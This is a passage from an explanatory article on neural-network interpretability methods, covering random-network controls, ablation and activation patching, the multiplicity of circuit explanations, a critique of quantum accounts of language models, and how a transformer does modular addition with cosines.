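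The experiment used several versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model. Others had either random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones, or the weights the model had before training. As a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

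The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of every version and sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each direction, then used the description to judge whether tokens marked as activating that direction were marked correctly. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions, while the noise control stayed near chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers, where the scores separated trained from random models.

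Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may supply the structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z as sparse as before. A random layer can therefore pass on the structure of language without having learned it. In toy experiments, random networks also appeared to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects is responsible in transformers.

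Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each direction's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In randomised models it stayed low, so most directions responded to one or a few particular tokens. A description such as "responds to the word *river*" is easy to write and check, which may be why these directions score so well. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found what trained models learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders miss it.

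*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. One runs the analysis on the real network and on B randomised copies, then counts how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that match or beat the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If eight match, p is 9/101, or about 0.09, which most researchers would not count as significant.

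The paper applies this to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the copies.

A probe on Pythia-160M that estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names gave a more encouraging result. The input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before any processing, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. So the model does learn something about where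 places are, but much of what the probe finds is already in the input embeddings.

What a comparison with a random network tests depends on which weights are randomised. In the geography test, the randomised copies kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have also tested what the embeddings contribute. A network that only ties with a random one may still contain the information. BERT's early layers probably contain plenty of information about parts of speech, because individual words reveal so much of it, and random layers preserve that information too.

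### The dispute over grid cells

Besides random networks, the choices researchers make when they train a network can also explain a matching pattern. A long argument about grid cells shows how much these choices can matter. A grid cell is a brain cell that fires at places forming a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Most neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, which means keeping track of position from one's own movements. Several groups trained artificial networks to do path integration and reported that grid-like units emerged, so the task itself seemed to produce them.

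In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the activation function and many other settings. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but very few had grid-like units.

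The form of the target output determined whether the networks developed grids. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps of activity centred on different places developed none. Grids appeared when each target was a bump surrounded by a dip, with carefully chosen proportions. The width of the bump set the spacing of the grid. Animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, while almost all of these networks had only one.

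Schaeffer and colleagues showed that path integration alone is unlikely to produce grids, so one term of the likelihood ratio is small. The other term, the probability of grids without path integration, may be larger than expected, because *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) had reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Li, Deng and Wang took this as a sign that grid coding is an effective representation in general. They may be right, but then a grid is weaker evidence of which task produced it.

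The paper drew a rebuttal, which drew two replies. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the exchange and think the need for fine-tuning is not a fatal objection, since the brain might be tuned that way. They consider the bumps with dips a more serious problem, because the brain's place cells, which the targets were supposed to imitate, don't seem to have that shape. They also find that newer models produce several sets of grid cells when they combine path integration with two other requirements. A non-linear method must be able to read position precisely from the code, and the activity must obey biological limits such as never going below zero. Path integration therefore looks like part of the explanation again, but not enough by itself.

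The best evidence about real grid cells came from an experiment that Dorrell and Whittington describe. Removing a type of receptor from part of the brain disrupted grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

One of the rival theories, the oscillatory-interference model, was an actual interference theory. In this model, a grid cell's firing pattern results from brain rhythms that drift in and out of phase as the animal moves. The idea is appealing because three sets of evenly spaced stripes laid across one another at 60° add up to a hexagonal lattice. In the competing attractor model, cells excite and inhibit one another so that a bump of activity forms, and movement signals push the bump along.

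Both models produce hexagons, so observing hexagons doesn't show which model is right. But the attractor model also needs cells that respond to both position and direction of travel, with connections shifted along that direction. Researchers found such cells, and the connections they estimated from the timing of the cells' signals matched the predicted shift. The interference model could not account for these cells, and the rhythmic effects that had motivated it are also reproduced by newer attractor models. Similarly, two different algorithms can produce the same periodic pattern in networks that add numbers around a clock face.

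### Removing a part, or copying one in

Testing an explanation on new inputs is the most direct way to distinguish it from competing explanations. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. XOR, for example, is a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The formulas |x − y| and x + y − 2xy both match it on all four pairs of 0s and 1s, so testing on those pairs cannot distinguish them. If both inputs are 0.5, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5.

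Researchers can test what a network computes by giving it new inputs, but two networks can compute the same thing in different ways. To learn which parts of a network its output depends on, researchers intervene on those parts. Ablation means removing a part, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Activation patching means recording an activation during one run and copying it into another run.

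A tiny network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how an ablation works and how it can go wrong. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either of them is 1. To find out what A does, first run the network normally and note that Y always equals X. Then fix A at 0, leave everything else alone and run both inputs again. Finally, compare the outputs with the originals:

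| Change | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B both fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two parts of a network, A and B, carry the same signal, removing either one alone makes no difference, which could wrongly suggest that neither does anything. Removing both shows that they carry the signal. Large networks often contain such backups, and another part may compensate for the one removed.

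Patching gives a different result. We first run the network with X = 1 and record A, which is 1. We then run it with X = 0 and replace A with the recorded value. The output becomes 1 instead of 0, so A can carry the signal on its own.

Patching can also miss parts that matter. Suppose the output were 1 only when A and B were both 1. Removing either one would destroy the signal, but copying only one of them into a run with X = 0 would not restore it. Roughly, ablation tests whether a part is necessary and patching tests whether it is sufficient, and a part can be one without being the other.

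Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, combined matched controls with both kinds of intervention. They studied latent reasoning models, which work through a problem by feeding their activations back in as "thoughts" instead of writing out steps in words. The task for one such model, Coconut, is to follow links through a graph. Earlier researchers found that its thoughts seemed to hold several possible paths at once, then narrow to the right one. They called this superposition, but it is different from both quantum superposition and the storing of features in overlapping directions.

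The control went through the same course of training but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so it couldn't feed anything back. It showed the same narrowing pattern. Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from each model and measured its accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | Graph task, intact | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
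| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI, a different latent reasoning model | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut did just as well on the graph task without its continuous thoughts, even though the pattern had looked most like a search there. It lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic without them.

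Since a backup might have hidden the thoughts' role in the graph task, Aswal and colleagues also tried patching. They ran a model on one problem (the clean run) and on another with a different answer (the corrupted run). Then they repeated the corrupted run with some activations copied from the clean one, and measured how far the output moved back:

recovery = 1 − (distance of patched output from clean output ÷ distance of corrupted output from clean output)

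If the corrupted output is 2 units from the clean one and patching reduces this distance to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. On the graph task, patching the words of the problem recovered much of the difference, but patching the thoughts recovered almost nothing. The two methods agree, which makes a hidden backup a less likely explanation. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together had a strong effect in Coconut and CODI.

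The version of Coconut with mixed training stages differs from the others. Removing its thoughts raised its arithmetic accuracy by about eight points, yet patching them strongly steered its answers. The thoughts apparently did influence the answers, and on balance made them worse. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the thoughts had no effect on the answers.

Patching can also create the effect it is supposed to detect. Copying an activation into an unfamiliar setting may switch on a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Critics concluded that explanations based on patching can therefore misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network.

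### Many explanations for one network

An explanation might pass all these tests while other explanations pass them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

They tried to explain it in two ways. In the first, they searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

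The second way was to start from an algorithm and search the network for places where it might be running. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", for example, or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse". Researchers test a proposed match by copying activations between runs and checking that the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each, so the same network passed a demanding causal test as an implementation of two different algorithms.

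As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and the problem could be milder in models that have to do many things at once. But Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any circuit found in the earlier layers could therefore continue in thousands of ways.

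Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always single one out. In the network with units A and B, keeping only A reproduces the output, and so does keeping only B. Both accounts are equally simple, and A and B play symmetrical roles in the network. Further interventions rule out both accounts. With X = 0, fixing A at 1 changes the output, which the account with only B can't explain. Fixing B at 1 likewise rules out the account with only A, leaving the explanation that includes both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends a wider range of interventions where several pathways could be responsible. If the evidence still fits more than one explanation, it recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the method happened to find.

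Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that works. But an equally good account without waves is a serious problem for someone who says that the network *really* works by interference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. For a wave account, that would mean finding an intervention for which it and its best rival predict different results.

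## Quantum descriptions of language models

The wave account of the skeleton network at least began with a pattern that people saw in the network. Quantum accounts of language models tend to begin with the equations of quantum mechanics and look for somewhere to apply them. Four different claims share the resulting vocabulary:

- An ordinary language model behaves like a quantum system.
- Human judgement follows the rules of quantum probability.
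- A language model built with complex amplitudes would work well.
- A trained network represents a quantum model of its data.

Evidence for one of these rarely supports another. None of them is about storing features in overlapping directions, which researchers also call superposition.

### Giving embeddings a phase

*Semantic Wave Functions* (Laine, 2025) is the most direct attempt to describe an ordinary language model in quantum terms. It starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. With an OpenAI embedding model, Laine found that the sentence "I want to talk about cats" has a similarity of 0.869 to "cats" and 0.792 to "dogs".

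These embeddings consist of real numbers, so they have no phase. Laine adds one by analogy with the double slit, treating each slit as a semantic context and the wave as the text under study. If the two waves have the same frequency and the phase of the first is set to zero, the intensity at position x is

P = A₁² + A₂² + 2·A₁·A₂·cos((k₁ − k₂)·x − φ₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are wave vectors, which give each wave's direction and wavelength, and φ₂ is the second wave's starting phase. Laine assumes that each wave vector is proportional to an embedding. At this point the proposal has some content, because the embeddings would determine the wavelengths and the intensity would vary predictably from place to place.

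Laine then evaluates the formula at x = 0. This multiplies the wave vectors by zero, so the wavelengths disappear, and the embeddings with them. To bring the embeddings back, Laine sets φ₂ equal to βθ, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings and β is a constant:

P = A₁² + A₂² + 2·A₁·A₂·cos(βθ)

Nothing in the derivation fixes β. A similarity of 0.869 corresponds to an angle of about 0.52 radians, and 0.792 to about 0.66. With both amplitudes equal to 1, the formula gives:

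| β | Intensity for "cats" | Intensity for "dogs" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.74 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 1.23 |
| 6.07 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 12.15 | 4.00 | 1.77 |

Depending on β, the sentence about cats can have any intensity from 0 to 4 with "cats", and for some values it matches "dogs" better. If β is 1, the formula is the squared length of the sum of two arrows and gives no information beyond the cosine. One could choose β using one pair of texts and test it on others, but this would require an independent way to measure P. Laine interprets P as the probability of a semantic interpretation but doesn't measure it.

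Laine also proposes a complex-valued similarity score and illustrates it with "I am happy" and "I am not happy". Each text is a mixture of "happy" and "sad", with magnitudes of 0.9 and 0.1 for one text and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. Laine picks the phases as example values. The score is 0.1798, which Laine considers low and takes as a sign that the measure captures the difference in meaning. With every phase set to zero, the score would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the chosen phases had almost no effect. Other phases could have reduced the score to 0.

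### Ten runs of a prompt

Laine also ran a small test on the language model GPT-4o. The prompt stated that the sun was shining, that it was morning and that it was dark, then asked whether the sky was blue. Laine ran it ten times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is:

| Answer | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No." | 6 | 9 |
| "No" | 3 | 0 |
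| "no" | 1 | 1 |

Laine treats the prompt as a superposition of possible answers and the frequencies as squared amplitudes, so a frequency of 0.6 gives an amplitude of about 0.77. But any probability can be written as a square, including those of a loaded die. Interference would require adding the amplitudes for different routes to the same answer before squaring, and the test doesn't combine any routes.

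Sampling temperature explains the change between the columns. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). Lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore raises each probability to the ninth power before rescaling. If the three answers were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 0.9, "No." would have a probability above 0.99 at temperature 0.1. The one "no" in the second column is surprising given these figures, but ten runs give only a rough idea of the true probabilities.

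Another difficulty is that Laine treats each word or phrase as a distinct basis state. Quantum basis states are perfectly distinguishable because their overlap with each other is 0, but Laine measured a similarity of 0.97 between "no" and "No" and 0.80 between "no" and "mono".

Laine is open about much of this. The paper calls its comparisons "analogies, not literal physical equivalences", acknowledges that standard embeddings don't support complex amplitudes, and describes its later interpretations, which involve "semantic charge" and a force field between meanings, as speculative. It also makes the reasonable engineering suggestion that embeddings with phases might record distinctions that cosine similarity misses, for instance by giving antonyms similar sizes and opposite phases. This would be a new kind of model, and its success or failure would not be evidence about how GPT-4o works.

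### A similarity computed with qubits

In a December 2025 sequel, *Quantum LLMs Using Quantum Computing to Analyze and Process Semantic Information*, Laine calculated the similarity of two sentences on an IBM quantum computer. One was about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, the other about a brown dog jumping over a lazy cat. Google's EmbeddingGemma model produced the embeddings, which were shortened from 768 numbers to 128 so that each position could have its own qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit.

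Suppose the two embeddings have 0.3 and 0.4 at some position. The program doubles these to 0.6 and 0.8 so that their squares add to 1, and uses them as the qubit's two amplitudes. An operation called a Hadamard gate then adds the amplitudes for one outcome and subtracts them for the other. The first outcome has probability (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98, which is 0.5 plus the product 0.6 × 0.8. Repeated measurements therefore give the product, and undoing the scaling gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The sum of all 128 products is the cosine similarity.

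The machine gave 0.8635 after 4,096 repetitions, and an ordinary calculation gives 0.8682. Laine says the work reveals a connection between language models and quantum mechanics, but the quantum interference happens in IBM's computer, not in the language model. The qubits don't interact with one another, and the embeddings are still real numbers, so the only phases are 0° and 180°. The same circuit could compare two shopping lists of 128 items, so using it to compare embeddings isn't evidence that language models are quantum-mechanical.

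### Quantum rules for human judgement

Quantum cognition is a field of psychology that uses the mathematics of quantum probability to model how people judge and decide. Maksimovic and Maksymov (2025), in *Transforming Traditional Neural Networks into Neuromorphic Quantum-Cognitive Models*, attribute much of the scepticism about it to confusion with the "quantum mind" hypothesis that quantum effects may influence thinking. Quantum cognition doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because it describes patterns in people's answers without specifying what produces them.

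*The cognitive triple-slit experiment* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2025) describes a standard example from quantum cognition, an experiment by the psychologist James Hampton. In the 1980s Hampton asked 40 students how well 24 foods fitted the labels "fruit", "vegetable" and "fruit or vegetable". Mushrooms scored low on the first two labels but highest of all on the third, where their score was almost double the average of the other two. Elderberries scored lower on the third label than their average on the first two. The physicist Diederik Aerts later modelled these deviations as constructive and destructive interference between two wave functions.

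The deviations are real, but using only two labels gives the interference model little chance to fail. If a food has the same probability p under each label, the model can give it any probability from 0 to 2p under the pair by adjusting the phase. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi themselves also offer an everyday explanation. "Fruit or vegetable" suggests doubt about which it is, so people pick a food that is hard to classify.

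### The three-slit check

The physicist Rafael Sorkin pointed out a test that removes the freedom to choose phases. Write P₁ for the intensity with only slit 1 open, P₁₂ with slits 1 and 2 open, and so on. The interference between slits 1 and 2 is P₁₂ − P₁ − P₂. With three slits, the standard quantum rule adds three amplitudes and squares the total. Squaring a sum produces terms for single slits and for pairs of slits, but none that involves all three. The three-slit intensity is therefore the three single intensities plus the three pairwise interferences, which simplifies to

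P₁₂₃ − P₁₂ − P₁₃ − P₂₃ + P₁ + P₂ + P₃ = 0

For example, amplitudes of 1, 1 and −1 add to 1, so P₁₂₃ is 1. Slits 1 and 2 together give 4, the other two pairs cancel and give 0, and each slit alone gives 1. The left side is 1 − 4 − 0 − 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The equation contains no phases, only quantities that an experimenter can measure. Bullets also satisfy it, because their probabilities add. A result of zero therefore can't show that something is quantum, but a result clearly different from zero rules out the simple quantum account.

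The first experiments on light, in 2009, found that any three-way effect was less than a hundredth the size of the two-way effects. Physicists have since realised that quantum mechanics predicts a three-way effect of only approximately zero, because some quantum paths loop through more than one slit. These loops matter when the wavelength is large compared with the slits or the gaps between them, and later experiments detected their effect. A small three-way effect in such conditions is therefore compatible with quantum mechanics.

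Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi ran a version of the check online with 213 people. Participants saw a row of 43 portions of food opposite a wall with one, two or three openings, through which a hungry animal would come. With one opening, they bet on which portion the animal would eat. With two or three, they picked the portion that would make it hardest for an opponent to guess which opening the animal had used. Each person made seven choices, worth seven points down to one, and the researchers converted the points into probabilities.

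With two openings, the most popular portions lay midway between them, and fewer choices clustered at the ends of the row. With three openings, there were two main peaks, one in each gap between openings. This does look a little like interference fringes.

To apply the check, one has to allow for the fact that the probabilities in each condition add up to 1. Opening two slits then halves the intensities, and opening three divides them by three, so the pair terms get a weight of ⅔ and the single terms a weight of ⅓. At the portion directly opposite the first opening, the published probabilities give

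0.040 − ⅔ × (0.037 + 0.008 + 0.039) + ⅓ × (0.175 + 0.023 + 0.008) ≈ 0.053

This is 0.549 of the highest three-opening probability in the row (0.096). Other ways of scoring the choices gave maximum deviations between 0.508 and 0.855, so the simple quantum rule fails.

The researchers conclude that participants considered all three openings together, and they compare this to the conditions in which looped paths matter. That comparison requires a consistent wavelength, but the width of the peak for a single opening implies a wavelength of 0.125 portions, while the position of the secondary peaks implies 1.5.

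They also offer an explanation that involves no waves. Suppose people think the probability that an animal came from a given opening is inversely proportional to the distance from that opening, and they look for the spot where the most likely opening has the lowest probability. This predicts peaks between the openings and a build-up at the ends. In the actual layout, however, the gaps have only a slight advantage. The most likely opening has a probability of 35.4% for a portion midway between two openings and 35.9% for one opposite the middle opening.

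The experiment's design may be a bigger problem than either explanation. The largest number in the calculation above, 0.175, comes from people guessing where an animal will go, while the numbers for two and three openings come from people trying to confuse an opponent. The physics experiment changes only the slits, but this one also changed the question, so the check might have failed whatever rule people's judgement follows.

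If the check had succeeded, the result would have applied to people, not to the language models trained on their writing. A network can learn to reproduce a human bias with ordinary weighted sums, just as it learns spelling mistakes.

### Building the phases in

A language model can also be designed to have amplitudes. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (Nebli, Saadatdoorabi and Yam, 2026) describes a model whose internal state is a list of N complex numbers. Each token rotates the state without changing its length. The model computes the probability of the next token using the Born rule, the standard quantum rule of summing amplitudes and squaring the magnitude of the sum. After "The bank was", the state would hold both meanings of "bank". The word "steep" would then shift the phases so that the financial meaning cancels and the river meaning grows.

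Their main result is a theorem about how large a state such a model needs. They construct tasks in which the right answer depends on two tokens separated by filler, and prove that a complex model with N amplitudes can solve each task exactly. They compare it with a model that also only rotates its state, but uses real numbers and a standard readout, in which each token's score is a weighted sum. Under one further assumption about the tasks, the real model needs at least N² − 2 numbers. For N = 100, that is at least 9,998 real numbers, compared with 100 complex ones, which a computer stores as 200 real ones.

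Most of that saving comes from the squaring. A weighted sum of two numbers a and b contains only a and b, whereas (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab also contains their product. Squaring a sum of N amplitudes gives the products of all the pairs, N² in total. Nebli and colleagues explain that a real-valued model with a squared readout might close the gap. They also use the Born rule to define the correct answers to their tasks, so the tasks suit the model by construction.

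The paper describes itself as "entirely theoretical" and proposes experiments without running them. It doesn't show that training would find good phases or that ordinary language contains problems of this kind. The paper states that the model runs on ordinary computers and that terms such as "wave function" refer to mathematical structures in the model.

If someone trained such a model and it worked well, we would learn that interference is useful, but nothing about models that weren't designed to use it. Tang's network was a similar case, because its designer put the phases into the signals.

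A diffusion language model starts from random or masked tokens and replaces them step by step until it has a text. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the equations for this process are a special case of the Lindblad equation, which describes a quantum system in contact with its surroundings. The paper shows precisely what an ordinary diffusion language model lacks compared with such a system.

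Physicists describe an uncertain quantum state with a square table of numbers called a density matrix. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and the other entries show whether those outcomes can interfere. If sentences A and B each have probability ½, ordinary uncertainty puts ½ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, while an equal superposition can have ½ in all four. The ordinary diffusion model can be described exactly in this way, as the special case without superposition. It uses only the diagonal entries, so the description contains no interference.

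Tanaka and colleagues then add the missing quantum element with a sampling method that starts from a superposition of two prompts, develops both versions of the text together, and picks one at the end. In their experiments, the chosen text could retain information from the other prompt. The same equations also led them to a rule for masking and rewriting tokens that the model is unsure about. Applying this rule at a suitable stage improved the quality of the text, as judged by another language model, but applying it too early caused repetition. The quantum formalism therefore helped them devise new methods, even though they found nothing quantum in the old one.

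### A qubit in the data

A network can also have a quantum description because of the data it learned from. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses "quantum" as a technical term for a class of processes that generate token sequences.

The classical class consists of hidden Markov models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but can update a probability for each state after every token. With three hidden states, these beliefs are points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that a transformer trained on the output of a three-state process contains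 this arrangement of points in its activations.

Some sequences would need infinitely many hidden states, yet a device with a single qubit of memory can generate them. Riechers and colleagues call these quantum processes and built one named the Bloch Walk. It emits the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. An observer's belief about the qubit is a point in a disc, with coordinates x and z, that starts at the centre. For the settings they used, the probability of the next token being 0 is ¼ × (1 + 0.275z), and for 1 it is ¼ × (1 − 0.275z). Tokens 2 and 3 follow the same pattern with x in place of z. The rules for updating a qubit then give:

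| Tokens so far | x | z | Probability that the next token is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.269 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.285 |
| 0, 2 | 0.275 | −0.264 | 0.232 |
| 2, 0 | −0.264 | 0.275 | 0.269 |

A 0 makes another 0 more likely, or less likely if a 2 comes in between. The order of the tokens matters too, since "0, 2" and "2, 0" lead to different points.

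These rules assign a point to every possible sequence, so the whole pattern of points is known before training. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on tokens alone to predict the next token. They then looked for a single affine map (weighted sums plus constants) from a network's activations to the points given by the rules.

They found one and tested how well it preserved the pattern by comparing the angles between mapped points, for pairs of sequences, with the angles predicted by theory. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the Bloch Walk, a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens gave an R² between 0.42 and 0.56. Untrained networks fitted the disc poorly, and the fit improved during training as their predictions improved.

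The networks are still classical. A belief about one qubit takes at most three real numbers, which an ordinary computer can store to high precision. Riechers and colleagues reject the idea that neural networks could replace quantum computers, because the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits. They estimate that imitating the 4,000 qubits needed to break RSA encryption would take about 2⁴⁰⁰¹ neurons, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

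Good prediction almost guarantees the match in this example, which is one reason for caution. The probabilities of tokens 0 and 1 differ by about 0.137z, so a network that predicts them correctly must have z available in some form. Most networks compute their final scores as weighted sums of the last layer's activations. For a perfect predictor, the difference between the scores for 0 and 1 would be within 3% of 0.55z everywhere in the disc. An affine map of the last layer would therefore recover the disc almost exactly, however the network arrived at its prediction.

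The same beliefs can also be described without the word "quantum", as vectors updated by linear rules. Riechers and colleagues treat classical and quantum processes as special cases of the wider class of processes that can be described this way. They report equally good matches for a "post-quantum" process that no finite quantum system could generate. They found that networks represent the smallest set of quantities that predicts the data. For some data, these are the quantities that describe a qubit.

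Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested a prediction that is less likely to hold automatically. They ran five processes side by side, two of them Bloch Walks, and merged each set of five outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing to mark the separate parts. A network could track all the combinations jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately in two dimensions, for a total of 10. Both methods predict equally well when the processes are independent. The transformers' activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, and Shai and colleagues could read all five predicted shapes from them. Larger networks with more than enough dimensions for joint tracking gave similar results.

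### The four claims under the five-part test

The test concerns what a trained network has learned, so it applies only loosely to human judgement and to a model that nobody has trained yet:

| Condition | Ordinary model as a quantum system (Laine) | Human judgement (triple-slit experiment) | Built-in amplitudes (Nebli and colleagues) | Quantum model of the data (Riechers and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
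| Measurable terms, fixed in advance | No; the phase is added and β is free | Answers are measurable; no wavelength fits them | Yes, by design | Yes; theory gives each point before training |
| The source's laws hold | Untested; the wavelength drops out | The simple three-slit rule fails | Yes, by design | Yes, for the belief points |
| A prediction that could fail and that rivals don't make | None | Yes, and it failed | Proposed | Partly; accurate prediction alone implies much of the match |
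| Interventions work as predicted | None | The openings changed, but so did the question | None yet | None reported |
| A different account for different training | Only through the ordinary similarity | Not applicable | Unknown | Yes; a triangle for one process, a disc for another |

Riechers and colleagues come closest to passing, and their theory is specific enough to supply the missing intervention. It would work best in a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one token to the next. Starting from x = 0, one could shift the activations so that z rises by 0.5 and x stays the same. The probability of a 0 should then rise by about 0.034, and the probabilities of 2 and 3 should not change. If the network next reads a 2, the shift should reverse its sign and lower the probability of a 0 by about 0.033. A network in which the disc is only a by-product of correct output could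 show the immediate changes, but there would be no reason to expect the reversal after a 2.

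## Modular addition, where a network does work by interference

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2 because 9 is 2 more than 7. For a modulus p there are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one.

Networks that learn modular addition often show grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after they have memorised the training data. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then worked out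 from its weights how it was adding. They use the word "interfere" in their explanation, and here it refers to quantities that are in the network.

### Adding with cosines

If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is 360°/7, or about 51°, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Sums wrap around automatically, because nine steps end at the same point as two. The steps can also be k times as large, where k is a whole number called the frequency. In radians, where a full turn is 2π, the angle for a number a is then 2πka/p, with p = 7 in this example.

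The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If A and B are the angles for the two inputs, the cosine of their sum is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar identity gives the sine. Using the same trick once more, the network compares the total with the angle of each candidate answer c, and adds the results for several frequencies:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

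For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of p, so every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer the cosines disagree and partly cancel. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
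| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would still score highest, at 1, but the best wrong answer would score 0.62. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

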